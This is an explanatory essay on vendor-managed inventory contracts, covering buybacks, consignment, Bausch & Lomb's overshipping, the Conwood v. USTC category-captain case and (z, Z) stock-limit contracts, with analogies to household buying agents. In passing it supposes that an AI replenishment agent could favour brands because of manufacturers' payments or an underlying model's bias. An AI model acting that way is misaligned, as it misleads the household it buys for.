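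**The supplier decides and the shop pays on delivery.** The supplier makes $3 on every calendar it ships, whether or not anyone buys it. At 60 calendars, the supplier earns $180 and the shop breaks even. At 100, the supplier earns $300, while the shop sells 50 on average, takes in $500, pays $700 and loses $200. At 200, the supplier earns $600 and the shop loses $900. The supplier always gains by sending more, so in the model it would send an unlimited number.

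**The supplier decides and owns the unsold calendars.** Under consignment, the supplier receives $7 for each calendar that sells, and each one costs it $4 whether or not it sells. It stocks calendars until the expected revenue from one more equals that cost, 7 × (1 − Q/100) = 4, which gives about 43. On average 34 of them sell. The supplier makes about $64, and the shop, which earns $3 per sale and bears no risk, makes about $101. Their total of $165 is more than the $135 they made when the shop ordered, but less than the $180 they could make together. The supplier stocks too little because it bears the full cost of every unsold calendar but gets only $7 of the $10 when one sells.

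**The supplier decides and refunds part of the price.** Under a buyback of $5, the supplier still makes $3 on each calendar at delivery and pays $5 back for each one left over. The last calendar is left over with probability Q/100, so the supplier stops where

3 = 5 × Q/100, which gives Q = 60.

The supplier makes a $180 profit on delivery and refunds $90 for the 18 unsold calendars, which leaves it with $90. The shop pays $420 for 60 calendars, takes in $420 from the 42 that sell and receives the $90 refund, so it also makes $90.

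| Terms | Who decides | Calendars shipped | Shop's profit | Supplier's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop pays $7 on delivery | Shop | 30 | $45 | $90 | $135 |
| Shop pays $7 on delivery | Supplier | 100 or more | −$200 or worse | $300 or more | $100 or less |
| Consignment at $7 | Supplier | 43 | $101 | $64 | $165 |
| Consignment at $8 | Supplier | 50 | $75 | $100 | $175 |
| $7 on delivery, $5 buyback | Supplier | 60 | $90 | $90 | $180 |

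Consignment does better at a higher wholesale price because the supplier gains more from each sale. At a low price, it can do worse than letting the shop decide how much to order. The supplier and the shop would choose the same quantity at a wholesale price of about $6.32, the square root of 4 × 10. At $6, the supplier would send 33 calendars on consignment, while a shop placing its own order would buy 40.

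### Getting the refund right

The number of calendars the supplier ships depends on the size of the refund. If it refunds less than $3 per unsold calendar, it still makes money on each one and has no reason to stop shipping. At $4 it ships 75. At $7, a full refund, it ships 43, the same as under consignment, because in both cases the supplier is paid only for the calendars that sell.

The right refund can be calculated from the prices alone. As a share of the retail price, it equals the supplier's share of the two firms' joint margin. Here the supplier earns $3 of a joint $6, so the refund is half of the $10 retail price, or $5. At a wholesale price of $8, the refund would be $6.67, and the supplier would make $120 and the shop $60. The firms can therefore divide the $180 as they like without changing the quantity. They also don't have to agree on a forecast, so neither gains by misstating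 one, which is useful when the supplier knows more about demand than the shop does.

Sainathan and Groenevelt also prove that a buyback that leads the shop to order the best quantity will lead the supplier to ship that quantity when the supplier decides. With a $5 refund, the shop would order 60. Under such a contract, either firm could make the decision without changing what the other earns or what it earns itself. If the shop pays on delivery, letting the supplier decide turns an order of 30 into a shipment with no upper limit. Whether a customer can safely let a supplier decide therefore depends heavily on contract terms it may have agreed to long before, when it still placed its own orders.

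Revenue sharing also works. Suppose the shop pays $2 on delivery and hands over half of the $10 when a calendar sells. It then pays $7 for a calendar that sells and $2 for one that does not, as it would with the $5 buyback, so the supplier again ships 60. Sainathan and Groenevelt show that the two contracts are equivalent in general. The delivery price has to be below the production cost, though, because at any price above $4 the supplier would again gain from every extra calendar. Sainathan and Groenevelt's definition of the contract allows only prices above the production cost, but their own formula gives $2 here.

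A sales rebate, in which the supplier pays the shop a bonus of, say, $5 for each sale beyond the thirtieth, is a sensible way to get a cautious shop to order more. But it doesn't limit how much the supplier sends when the supplier chooses the quantity, because the bonus depends on sales and demand never exceeds 100. The average bonus can't rise above $122.50, however many calendars the supplier sends, while each extra one brings in another $3. Sainathan and Groenevelt find that the supplier's best quantity is infinite even if the rebate is far larger than the wholesale price.

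A limit on returns can fail in the same way. Suppose the supplier takes back unsold calendars at the full $7, but only up to 20 percent of what it shipped. Even when the shop has more than it could ever sell, the supplier can spend $40 making ten more calendars, refund two and keep $56 for the other eight, so it sends them. A household that may return only part of an oversized delivery is in the shop's position. Sainathan and Groenevelt propose reversing this contract, so that the shop bears the loss on unsold calendars up to a fifth of the shipment and the supplier takes back any beyond that. At a wholesale price of $6.49, this leads the supplier to ship 60 calendars.

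A flat fee has a different weakness. If the shop pays $90 for the season plus $4 for each calendar, the supplier makes $90 whatever it sends, so it has no reason to ship too many but also no reason to choose 60 over 10. An independent agent paid only a fixed monthly fee by the household is in much the same position. Its only reason to get the number right is the risk of losing the customer.

### Refusal, repeat business and deadlines

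Real suppliers don't ship an infinite number of calendars. The model assumes that the shop accepts whatever arrives and that the two firms deal with each other only once. Sainathan and Groenevelt suggest that future work look at contracts that evolve over time.

In Cachon's review, a supplier cannot make a shop accept more than it ordered, because the shop could go to court. Under VMI the shop no longer places orders, so what it can refuse depends on the limits in the contract, such as a maximum stock level. Bausch & Lomb's distributors still had the right to refuse, yet 30 of the 32 took part when refusing meant losing their authorised status. A household loses less by cancelling an agent than a distributor does by losing its main brand, but it has to notice the extra bottles first.

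Repeat business should restrain a supplier too. Suppose the calendar supplier can either ship 30 calendars every year, as the shop would have ordered, and earn $90 each time, or ship 100 once, earn $300 and lose the customer. Shipping 30 a year earns $270 over three years and $360 over four. Overstocking is therefore more profitable only if the supplier expects the relationship to last three years or less, or if the person deciding cares only about the next three years.

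At Bausch & Lomb the relevant period was about two weeks, because the division had a yearly target and the cost of the December lenses fell in the following year. A buyback therefore restrains a supplier only if whoever chooses the quantity is also affected by the cost of the refund. Sainathan and Groenevelt suggest that adequate contracts might have removed the company's incentive to overship. But distributors who accounted for 59 percent of the December sales had assurances that they could return lenses or renegotiate, and the company shipped the lenses anyway. The staff who made the promises wanted the sales in 1993, and the refunds came out of later results that they may have cared about less.

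The promises also changed the distributors' behaviour. They kept buying traditional lenses in early 1994 despite already having a year or two of stock. Many did so because they did not plan to resell the December lenses and believed they could return them. The division's first-quarter sales of traditional lenses to distributors were 304 percent above its plan. A customer who can return everything has little reason to sell, use or look after its stock.

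Households have the opposite problem. Returning a bottle of detergent means finding a box and going to the post office, so many people would keep the seventh bottle. A shop that offers full refunds but rarely has to pay them gains from each extra bottle, much like the supplier in the calendar example that refunds less than $3.

Reputation also matters under consignment, where the risk is too little stock. A shopper who finds no calendars may buy another brand next year. If each such shopper costs the supplier $1 in later profit, the supplier ships 50 calendars instead of 43. Cachon's version of the model includes such a penalty for both firms. A supplier with a strong brand might therefore keep a consigned shelf fuller than Sainathan and Groenevelt's model implies. This is another reason to be careful about their explanation of Spartan.

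More frequent deliveries reduce the problem of unsold goods, because a supplier that can send more next week has less to guess. Kmart and Whitehall-Robins, the maker of Advil painkillers, replaced preseason bulk discounts with weekly forecasts and deliveries, which reduced returns, according to the older study on the blog. Detergent is easier still, since a household can use any extra the next month. The calendar example fits yoghurt, party food and school supplies better than detergent.

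### Payment at the till

Walmart lets suppliers make stocking decisions but doesn't pay for their mistakes. It pays for VMI goods only when customers buy them, which keeps unsold stock off its books, as MHL News points out. Suppliers shift part of the burden to their own suppliers by asking for smaller, more frequent deliveries.

The calendar example shows why a retailer would want this. When the shop stops ordering for itself and moves to consignment at the same $7 price, its profit rises from $45 to $101 and the supplier's falls from $90 to $64. If the supplier could raise its price to $8, the shop would make $75 and the supplier $100, and both would be better off than when the shop ordered. Whether a supplier can raise its price depends on its bargaining power, and few have much against Walmart. The example also leaves out the cost of the money tied up in the goods. Sainathan and Groenevelt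 mention Air Products and Chemicals, an industrial supplier whose customers wanted to hold no stock of their own, which would have tied up more of the supplier's working capital.

Paying suppliers only when shoppers buy the goods also removes the incentive to ship excess stock to raise reported revenue, as Bausch & Lomb's lens division did. When the company corrected its accounts, it treated the 1.8 million lenses shipped in December 1993 as consigned stock and recorded revenue only when distributors sold them. Had it done so from the start, the shipment would have added almost nothing to its 1993 results.

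Walmart can pay this way because its scanners record every sale, so the supplier does not have to take anyone's word for what sold. Households usually have no such record of the detergent they use. To pay by the wash, a household would need a device that measures its use, or a shop willing to trust the household's own count.

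## Conwood v. United States Tobacco: a supplier that advised shops on its rivals' products

Buybacks and consignment affect how much a supplier sends but not which brand a shop stocks, because a VMI supplier normally restocks only its own goods. Campbell ranked pallets of its own soups against each other, but it never had to choose between its tomato soup and another maker's. An agent that buys detergent for a household has to choose between brands with every order.

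The best business evidence on choosing between brands comes from category captains, manufacturers that advise a shop on, or manage, a whole product category, including rivals' brands. The French supermarket chain Carrefour, for example, has used Colgate as its captain for oral care, according to *When Should Retailers Use a Category Captain* (Gabrielsen, Johansen and Shaffer, 2018). The captain sees the shop's sales figures for every brand and recommends which products to add or drop and where to place products on the shelf.

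A biased captain is harder to catch than a VMI supplier that sends too much, because the shop can count extra stock but has no record of the sales it loses when it drops a popular brand on the captain's advice.

### Advice about snuff

In 1998 Conwood, an American tobacco company, sued its larger rival, United States Tobacco (USTC), for illegally keeping competitors out of the market for moist snuff. A jury found for Conwood, and the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the verdict in *Conwood Company v. United States Tobacco Company* (2002). The opinion describes the evidence, but it is not a neutral account, because the judges had to read the evidence in Conwood's favour.

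Moist snuff is finely chopped tobacco that users hold between the cheek and gum. USTC, which makes Copenhagen and Skoal, was the only seller for sixty years until rivals entered in the late 1970s. By the time of the trial it had 77 percent of American sales and Conwood had 13.5 percent. Two smaller companies, Swedish Match and Swisher, had the rest. In the mid-1990s Conwood and Swedish Match introduced half-price brands, and a 1996 internal USTC report listed limiting their growth as a goal.

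Shops sell snuff from racks, with cans of a single brand in each slot. Because the law restricts tobacco advertising elsewhere, the rack and its sign are a maker's best chance to win a customer. During the 1990s many shops began to manage snuff as a category, and United States Tobacco (USTC) advised them on which brands to carry and how to display them.

USTC's sales staff argued that brands should get shelf space in proportion to their sales, which is sensible advice if the adviser applies it to every brand. In 1997 a USTC manager in Houston reported that he had persuaded Fiesta Supermarkets to drop 12 competing brands and keep only two. Fiesta's buyer objected that USTC's own Flavor Packs sold less than most of the brands being dropped. The manager kept Flavor Packs on the shelf anyway, then wrote that the buyer had made "a very valid point" and that USTC was not being entirely honest with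 its partners.

A wholesale distributor, David Waller, testified that USTC gave shops "skewed" national sales figures that did not always match local sales. Even accurate national figures can mislead a shop. If a brand has 13 percent of sales nationally but 30 percent in one town, a shop there that follows the national figure gives the brand less than half the space its local sales justify. Conwood employees testified that USTC also inflated its sales data. Conwood was the plaintiff, so their testimony carries less weight than the Fiesta report, which a USTC manager wrote to a colleague.

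Other internal documents concern the cheaper brands. A regional vice president and a director of national accounts discussed staying on as captain in some Texas stores, where USTC might "control the number of price value product introductions". "Price value" was the company's term for half-price snuff. In 1998 an employee was worried about Swedish Match's cheaper Timberwolf in Circle K shops in Washington State. He wrote that because USTC controlled the displays, shoppers would find it difficult to notice the price difference, although some were always looking for a bargain.

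Shoppers seem to have paid for this. Morton Kamien, an expert witness for Conwood, calculated that the retail price of snuff rose by 7 cents for every 10 percent increase in USTC's slots, on cans that cost between $1.50 and $3. This is a correlation, so USTC may have had more slots in places where snuff was already expensive.

### Why shops listened

Robert Blattberg, a professor of retailing who also testified for Conwood, explained why shops were easy to mislead. Only about 7 percent of the population used moist snuff, so many shops gave it little attention, even though it earned a high profit for the space it took up. No chain, not even Wal-Mart, had anyone who worked only on snuff. USTC's documents showed its staff were aware that they knew more about prices, products and profitability than the shops' buyers did. Manufacturers also often had market data that the shops lacked.

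Shops tended to assume that the biggest supplier had the most to offer as an adviser. One USTC representative wrote that "most retailers want the top dog running things". Shops that reason this way choose the adviser with the most to lose from a rival's growth.

USTC also got shops to cooperate for little money. In 1998 it offered them a discount of up to 0.3 percent for sharing sales data, joining its promotions or giving its racks the best position. A shop that bought $10,000 of snuff a year would have saved at most $30. Within a couple of months, 37,000 retailers accounting for 80 percent of USTC's snuff volume had signed up.

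Most household purchases fall into small categories in this sense. Few people would spend an hour checking an agent's choice of dishwasher tablets for bias, whether the bias came from a manufacturer's payments or from the underlying AI model.

### A billion-dollar verdict

The jury deliberated for four hours and awarded Conwood $350 million, which the trial court trebled to $1.05 billion under antitrust law. The award covered more than bad advice, since USTC's sales staff had also removed Conwood's racks from shops and thrown them away. Conwood's chairman testified that in some months the company replaced as many as 20,000 racks, at a cost of up to $100,000. According to one Conwood salesman, his USTC counterpart said his own bonus depended on how many Conwood racks he got out of the stores. The judges considered the destroyed racks, the misleading advice and the exclusive agreements as parts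 of one campaign. Conwood objected to how USTC used its position as captain, not to its having that position.

Richard Leftwich, an accounting expert, estimated Conwood's damages. He found that in states where Conwood already had at least 15 percent of the market in 1990, its share grew by an average of 6.5 points by 1997. Where it had at least 20 percent, its share grew by an average of 8.1 points. In other states it grew much less. Leftwich assumed that without USTC's conduct Conwood would have grown equally fast everywhere, and on that basis he put its loss at between $313 million and $488 million. He found no such pattern before 1990, or in loose-leaf tobacco, which USTC did not sell. These checks suggest that something changed in the snuff market around 1990, but they don't show how much of the effect came from misleading advice, destroyed racks or lawful competition.

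### Shops that checked for themselves

Some shops did not depend on USTC's advice. Larry Luckett, who chose the snuff for the supermarket chain Kroger, testified that a supplier that tried to use category management to control competition in his stores would be "committing suicide". Kroger compared suppliers' suggestions with its own analysis and did not give USTC all the slots it asked for. Wal-Mart apparently rejected USTC's request for space equal to its market share. Conwood's own chairman could not name a shop that let a competitor make the final decision about its snuff section.

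But having the final say did not always protect a shop. Fiesta's buyer noticed the flaw in the advice and could reject it, yet Flavor Packs stayed. At Wal-Mart, Conwood's share fell from about 12 percent before 1997 to 6.5 percent by the trial. Conwood's sales manager blamed USTC's exclusive racks and its restrictions on Conwood's distribution. An exclusive rack holds several makers' brands, but only one maker supplies the rack and advertises on it. Wal-Mart had invited manufacturers to compete to design its rack in 1996, and Conwood chose not to enter, so it may have caused part of the loss itself.

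Annual sales across the whole market rose by 16 million pounds in weight between 1990 and 1999, and the number of brands rose from 28 to 40. USTC argued that this proved competition was healthy. Conwood replied that the market would have grown faster without USTC's conduct, which is possible but hard to prove.

### Klein and Wright's defence

In *Antitrust Analysis of Category Management* (2006), economist Benjamin Klein and law professor Joshua Wright argue that the court misunderstood what a category captain is for. In their account, a manufacturer pays a shop to promote its goods, and the shop can charge the manufacturer more if it promises most of its customers to that brand. But some shoppers insist on other brands, so the shop lets the manufacturer choose the range, on the understanding that the manufacturer will favour its own goods but keep enough of the others to satisfy those shoppers.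 On this view, the shop knowingly accepts some bias in return for payment, and competition leads shops to pass that payment on to shoppers as lower prices or better service.

The shop can protect itself by dismissing the captain. Klein and Wright compare what a captain gains by pushing out too many rivals with what it would lose if the shop ended the arrangement. Suppose a manufacturer expects to be captain for five years and the job is worth $1,000 a year. Dropping a popular rival would bring it another $200 a month until the shop noticed. If the shop notices and dismisses the captain after six months, the captain has gained $1,200 and loses $4,500 in future profit. If the shop takes three years, the captain has gained $7,200 and loses $2,000. The captain breaks even if the shop takes about 18 months.

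The outcome therefore depends on how quickly the shop notices. Klein and Wright think that a shop can easily detect a cheating captain, and they point out that there is no evidence that large numbers of shops dismissed USTC. A chain store organisation even gave USTC an award for its category management, based on a survey of retailers. This is good evidence about the racks, since a missing rack is easy to see, but weaker evidence about sales figures, because a shop that does not know its data is misleading has no reason to complain.

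Klein and Wright are more persuasive about the size of the harm. Fewer than 10 percent of shops had USTC's exclusive racks, and Conwood's products were in 81 percent of outlets, compared with 87 percent for USTC. Shops could also go elsewhere for advice, since Swisher and Swedish Match had served as captains for some large retailers. Conwood had considered developing the ability to do the same and decided against it. Klein and Wright also criticise Leftwich's estimate for attributing all of Conwood's slow growth to USTC's illegal conduct. These points weaken the case for a billion-dollar award, but they don't show that the advice was honest.

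### Yogurt, frozen food and a store's own brand

Contracts with category captains are usually confidential, so Zhu (2021), in *Inference and Impact of Category Captaincy*, used sales data to work out which American retailers had a yogurt captain. Dannon and Yoplait each had about a quarter of national sales. But Dannon sold twice as much as Yoplait in about a quarter of retail chains, and the reverse was true in about a third.

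Zhu estimated how much of each brand's sales its prices and product features could explain. If a brand sold better in a chain than these factors predicted, Zhu took this as a sign of better placement, such as space at eye level. A statistical model then used this measure and the number of products each brand had in the chain to sort the chains into those with Dannon as captain, those with Yoplait and those with none. About 70 percent of the chains appeared to have a captain, which matched what industry experts told Zhu.

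Chains that seemed to have a captain also priced the captain's yogurt differently. Normally a manufacturer adds a markup to its cost, and the shop adds another. Suppose a pot costs 20 cents to make, and a shop would sell 100 pots at a price of zero and one fewer for each cent it charges. If each firm sets its markup to maximize its own profit, the manufacturer charges the shop 60 cents, the shop charges customers 80 cents, and they sell 20 pots for a combined profit of $12. If they set the retail price together to maximize their combined profit, they charge 60 cents, sell 40 pots and make $16. Zhu's tests indicated that captains removed the second markup from their own yogurt but not from their rivals'.

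Zhu then simulated shops without each of the captain's advantages.

| Change in the simulation | Captain's market share | Shoppers' welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Second markup returns to the captain's yogurt | −53.9% | −7.8% |
| Captain gets only average placement | −44.4% | +8.4% |
| Dannon's shops carry the range of a shop without a captain | −76.8% | +10.3% |

Shoppers gain from the captain's lower prices but lose from its better placement and the distorted range. The rows overlap, so they can't be added up. In the published version of *Inference and Impact of Category Captaincy*, captaincy raises the captain's market share. It can also raise consumer welfare by about 5 percent because of the lower prices, so shoppers can be better off even with a biased captain.

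All of this depends on Zhu having identified the captains correctly. A chain's customers may just like Yoplait, or the chain may have some other deal with the company. *Economic Impact of Category Captaincy* (Viswanathan, Narasimhan and John, 2021) instead identified which retailers had captains with a manufacturer's help. The study covers one frozen food category in 24 American chains across eight local markets, from March 2010 to December 2011. Manufacturers in this category already delivered and restocked their own products, whether or not a chain had a captain. Appointing a captain mainly changed who chose the range, so the study separates the choice of brands from the decision about how much to send.

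Viswanathan and colleagues inferred the cost of stocking a product from what chains and captains chose to carry. If a chain leaves out a product that would have earned it $500 in a quarter, stocking that product presumably costs more than $500. They found that each product cost less to manage under a captain than when the retailer managed the category itself. Captains also added products that the retailer would not have carried, and they favoured their own products. In the estimates, retailers always gained, shoppers sometimes gained, and the captain's closest rivals could lose. The data contained few changes of captain, and the results depend on a model of why firms choose to work together, so the researchers advise caution about applying the results elsewhere.

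A before-and-after study of one supermarket chain gives a different picture of who benefits. Alan, Dotson and Kurtuluş (2017), in *On the Competitive and Collaborative Implications of Category Captainship*, followed 110 products in a shelf-stable food category for 52 weeks. The captain had pointed out that the chain's prices in the category averaged 72 cents, 7 cents above the rest of the market. In week 21 the chain changed its prices and range on the captain's advice.

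Category sales rose by 37 percent, but the later period included Thanksgiving, Christmas and Easter. After adjusting for the season, partly with data on online recipe searches, Alan and colleagues attributed a 19.1 percent rise to the captain. The captain's own sales rose by 42.4 percent and the store brand's by 13.9 percent. Other manufacturers' results ranged from a 33.4 percent fall to a 37.1 percent rise.

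Products similar to the captain's, its closest competitors, became more widely available, while products similar to the store's own brand became less available because the chain was protecting that brand. Without this protection, category sales would have risen by an estimated 23.2 percent. The data did not include profit margins, so the chain may still have made more money by protecting its brand. The study covered only one chain and had no comparison group, so it cannot rule out the effects of other changes around the same time. But it does suggest that a shop's agent might favour the shop's own detergent even if no manufacturer influenced the agent.

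### Firewalls and a share of the profit

An information firewall bars a captain's staff who see confidential data from passing it to colleagues who could use it against rivals. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, recommends strict firewalls inside a captain's company. Nijs, Misra and Hansen (2014), in *Outsourcing Retail Pricing to a Category Captain*, ran simulations with and without these firewalls. According to Viswanathan and colleagues' summary, a captain that sets retail prices benefits society only if it may coordinate wholesale and retail prices across manufacturers and retailers, and a firewall that blocks this coordination makes the arrangement inefficient.

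This finding concerns prices and comes from a simulation. A regulator might still want a firewall to stop a captain from passing one shop's plans to another. But a firewall would have done little about USTC's advice, because its staff did not need a rival's secrets to leave Flavor Packs off the list of poor sellers.

Gabrielsen and colleagues looked for a contract that would make the advice less biased. In their mathematical model, a shop has room for one product, and each manufacturer knows how well its own will sell but not how well the others will. Suppose every brand of yogurt sells for $1 a pot, costs nothing to make, and is equally likely to sell any number of pots from 0 to 100. Without a captain, manufacturers compete until they are selling to the shop at cost, and the shop picks a brand at random. It sells 50 pots on average and makes $50.

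Now suppose at least three manufacturers bid to be captain, and the shop gives the winner its entire retail profit on whichever brand it stocks. The captain then has no reason to favour its own brand, and recommends it only if it expects the brand to sell 50 pots or more. This happens half the time, and the brand then sells 75 pots on average. Otherwise the shop stocks a rival brand and sells 50. Average sales are 62.5 pots, for a profit of $62.50, all of which the shop collects through the bids.

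If the captain gets only a tenth of the retail profit, its wholesale markup matters more. It charges the shop about 17 cents a pot, so it makes 25 cents on each pot of its own brand and 10 cents on each pot of a rival's. It recommends its own brand whenever it expects that brand to sell at least 20 pots, even though a rival's would sell 50 on average. Average sales fall to 58 pots. The shop still follows the advice because it cannot do better by ignoring it.

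With only two manufacturers, the shop may prefer a biased captain. An unbiased captain might recommend the rival's product even at a high price, so the rival charges 50 cents. If the captain gets half the retail profit and is therefore biased, the rival cuts its price to about 45 cents so that the captain might still recommend its product. The captain and the shop together then make $53.40, slightly more than the $53.10 they make with an unbiased captain. When the captain's share is below about 37 percent, both manufacturers also bid against each other for the job, and the shop collects the higher bids.

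Something similar seems to have happened at the British supermarket chain Tesco. Gabrielsen and colleagues cite a 2016 investigation by the Groceries Code Adjudicator, the UK's supermarket regulator, which found that suppliers had paid large sums, often millions of pounds, to be captains or to take part in price reviews. Some said they feared their products would suffer if a competitor advised Tesco.

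A shop that accepts a biased captain at least gets the money from the bids. When a brand pays the company that runs a household's agent, the household gets nothing unless the company passes some of the money on, for example by charging a lower fee. The household therefore has less reason than Tesco to tolerate bias.

*Competitive Exclusion in Category Captain Arrangements* (Gundlach and Loff, 2018) lists safeguards besides paying the captain differently, namely co-captains, outside consultants, time limits and a review of the captain's recommendations. Kroger does such a review by comparing suggestions with its own analysis, which requires a buyer who knows the category.

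### When each supplier restocks its own brand

A shop can also let each manufacturer restock its own brand, so that none gains power over its rivals. Mishra and Raghunathan argue in *Retailer- vs. Vendor-Managed Inventory and Brand Competition* that competition between the manufacturers then benefits the shop.

Suppose a shop makes $2 on a bottle of either of two detergents, and half the shoppers who find their usual brand sold out buy the other one. When one brand runs out, the shop loses only $1 on average per shopper who wanted it. The manufacturer loses the whole sale, so it wants to keep more on the shelf than the shop would. It also wants enough to serve shoppers who switch when the other brand runs out. When both manufacturers set their own stock under VMI, the shop ends up with fuller shelves and more sales.

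Kim used the same model in 2008 but reached conflicting conclusions about when VMI benefits the shop. According to *Retailer- vs. Vendor-managed inventory in the presence of consumer response* (2024), the two papers disagreed because they made different assumptions about demand that remains unmet after some shoppers switch brands. A shopper who refuses to switch might come back next week or buy the detergent elsewhere, and a shop with loyal customers loses less from an empty shelf. The 2024 paper includes these responses in the model and finds that VMI's value to the shop and to each manufacturer depends on how readily shoppers switch brands and how loyal they are to the store.

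The shop's gain would also depend on who pays for the extra stock. Under plain VMI the shop does, and the cost could offset some of the benefit of the extra sales. A household is worse off still, because it doesn't resell what it stocks. If two manufacturers each ran an agent that restocked its own detergent, both would have reason to keep the cupboard full so that the family never opened the other brand. The family would rarely run out, but it would have twice as many bottles to store.

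## Save Mart's order approval and contracts with minimum and maximum stock

Save Mart, a California supermarket company, lets suppliers work out how much to send to its warehouses, but its own buyers approve every order. Order approval and stock limits restrict what a supplier can send even if it would profit from sending more, whereas buybacks and consignment protect the customer by changing what the supplier earns from unsold goods.

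Save Mart describes its vendor-managed inventory process on its supplier website. A buyer and a supplier agree on a stock level for the supplier's products in Save Mart's distribution centres. Save Mart sends the supplier its warehouse stock figures every day, including weekends. When stock runs low, the supplier sends an order acknowledgment, which Save Mart's system treats as an incoming purchase order. The buyer then approves the order or suggests changes, and the supplier usually arranges the truck.

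The agreed level lets the buyer check an order quickly. If the level for a detergent is 500 bottles and the warehouse has 300, the buyer can approve an order for 200 without further thought, but not one for 600. Save Mart also forbids suppliers from resending an acknowledgment without permission, because a duplicate can crash its warehouse system. A household's replenishment agent that retries an order after a network error could buy the same detergent twice, unless the shop's system detects the duplicate.

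*Best Practice in Implementing VMI* (Hammer and Bernasconi, 2016), a handbook for European consumer goods firms, calls a programme co-managed inventory if the supplier's order is only a recommendation until the customer approves it. Under VMI, the order is a firm instruction to deliver the goods and bill the customer. By these definitions, Save Mart's programme is co-managed inventory, although Save Mart calls it VMI.

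In a 2014 survey reported in the handbook, experts estimated that VMI covered more than 75 percent of consumer goods replenishment in Switzerland and close to half in Germany and France, but less than 10 percent in most other countries. Hammer and Bernasconi warn that firms sometimes say VMI when they mean co-managed inventory, so some of the customers counted in these estimates may still approve every order.

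Approving orders takes time. The handbook places the customer's ordering cost under co-managed inventory between those of ordinary ordering and VMI. At Spartan Stores, buyers who kept checking their suppliers' work saved little labour. A buyer who has approved 40 sensible orders in a row may also stop reading them. A household that has to approve every bottle of detergent may prefer to set limits once and let the agent order within them.

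### Two levels and a penalty on each side

A minimum-maximum contract sets such limits in advance. The shop chooses a lower stock level, z, and an upper one, Z, and the supplier pays a penalty for each unit below z or above Z. Between the two levels, the supplier decides what to send and when. Magee proposed a range of this kind in 1958, and the contract adds the penalties.

Hammer and Bernasconi treat agreed minimum and maximum stock levels as a normal part of VMI. They suggest stating the levels in days of sales instead of units when a supplier delivers straight to stores, so that the limits change with demand. A maximum of eight days is 80 bottles for a shop that sells 10 a day, and 40 if its sales halve.

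Fry, Kapuscinski and Olsen (2001), in *Coordinating Production and Delivery Under a (z, Z)-Type Vendor-Managed Inventory Contract*, worked out what this freedom is worth to the supplier. The contract was already used in practice, and Verheijen (2010), in *Vendor-Buyer Coordination in Supply Chains*, notes that their paper discusses three actual cases. Güneş (2010), in *Inventory Management Through Vendor Managed Inventory in a Supply Chain*, explains that the supplier in their model produces on a fixed schedule but can deliver in any period. If the supplier runs short, it must get the goods elsewhere at a higher cost.

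Suppose a shop sells 10 bottles of detergent a day and has 30 left on Monday morning. Under ordinary ordering, the shop requests 50 more to bring its stock to 80. The supplier has only 20 and won't finish its next batch until Thursday, so it buys the other 30 from another factory for an extra $3 each, or $90 in total.

Now suppose the two firms have a contract with a minimum of 20 bottles, a maximum of 80, and a penalty of 50 cents a day for each bottle outside that range. The supplier sends 20 bottles on Monday, which brings the shop's stock to 50. If the shop sells 10 a day, it has 20 left on Wednesday night, and the supplier can send the rest on Thursday without paying a penalty. If the shop sells 15 a day, it has 5 left on Wednesday night, and the supplier pays $7.50 for being 15 bottles short. That is still much less than $90, and the shop has not run out.

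Fry and colleagues compared the contract with retailer-managed inventory in which the supplier also sees the shop's data, so access to the data alone cannot explain any difference in performance. The contract did significantly better in many settings and worse in others.

According to Güneş, when buying in goods was expensive and demand varied a lot, it came close to the result a single owner of both firms would achieve. The detergent example suggests why. If the other factory charged only 10 cents extra per bottle, waiting until Thursday would save $3 instead of $90. If demand were perfectly steady, the supplier could plan its batches so it never ran short.

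Verheijen concludes from the results that these contracts beat traditional arrangements in most circumstances if the customer chooses the minimum and maximum levels, z and Z, correctly. With a minimum of 70 and a maximum of 80, the supplier in the example would have to send 10 bottles every day to avoid a penalty, so it would have no more freedom than under daily orders.

### What the supplier does inside the range

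Verheijen points out that a wide range lets the supplier save money at the shop's expense, for example by waiting until it can fill a truck. Suppose the same shop, which sells 300 bottles a month, pays 20 cents a month to keep each bottle in stock, and the supplier refills whenever stock falls to 20. If the supplier sends 20 bottles at a time, it makes 15 deliveries a month and the shop holds 30 bottles on average. If it sends 60 at a time, it makes five deliveries and the shop holds 50, which costs the shop an extra $4 a month. If each delivery costs the supplier $20, the larger loads save it $200, and the two firms together gain $196. If the truck passes the shop anyway and each stop costs only 20 cents, the supplier saves just $2, but it will still send the larger loads because the contract doesn't charge it for the shop's extra $4.

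A shop that restocks a family's cupboard saves on packing and driving by sending fewer, larger parcels, and the family has to find room for them. This is a plausible problem for households, but it doesn't explain why Fry and colleagues' contract sometimes did worse, because their model leaves out delivery costs.

Verheijen's remedy is for the supplier to pay the customer more for allowing a higher maximum stock. In the example, raising the maximum from 40 bottles to 80 costs the shop $4 a month. A supplier that saves $200 would pay $20 for the extra space, but one that saves $2 would not offer enough, and the maximum would stay at 40. The payment leads to larger loads only when they save the supplier more than they cost the shop. Verheijen found that it produced considerable savings and decisions close to the best possible for the two firms together.

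He prefers it to a fixed yearly payment for joining the scheme. The two firms base a fixed payment on how they expect each other to behave, but once they agree on it, either may gain by behaving differently. A supplier that pays the same $20 at every stock level has no reason to keep the loads small.

### Choosing the penalties

A shop that writes the contract also has to set the penalties. In *Optimal (z, Z)-type contracts for vendor-managed inventory*, Lee and Cho (2018) analysed this choice for a retailer that sets the minimum and maximum stock levels and both penalties. The supplier accepts only if its cost under the contract is no higher than its reservation cost, the most it is willing to bear. Under mild conditions, the contract that is best for the retailer also leads the supplier to do what is best for the two firms together.

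They also examined a simpler version in which the supplier pays a penalty for stockouts and a share of the holding cost. This amounts to setting both the minimum and the maximum at zero, so the supplier pays something for every bottle on the shelf and every bottle the shop owes a customer.

Suppose the supplier pays 10 cents a day for each bottle left at closing time and $1.90 for each bottle that shoppers wanted and could not get. By the same reasoning as in the calendar example, it stops adding bottles when the chance of having enough for the day reaches

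1.90 / (1.90 + 0.10) = 95 percent.

Doubling both penalties leaves this figure unchanged but doubles the supplier's bill. The ratio between the penalties therefore determines the amount of stock, and their size determines whether the supplier signs. If the penalties would cost the supplier $60 a month and choosing its own delivery days saves it only $40, it refuses. If the shop halves both penalties, they cost the supplier $30, so it accepts and keeps the same stock.

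Lee and Cho found that the simpler contract may perform well compared with the best minimum-maximum contract, depending on factors such as the supplier's reservation cost. It spares the shop from choosing two stock levels, which helps a customer that doesn't know its own demand well.

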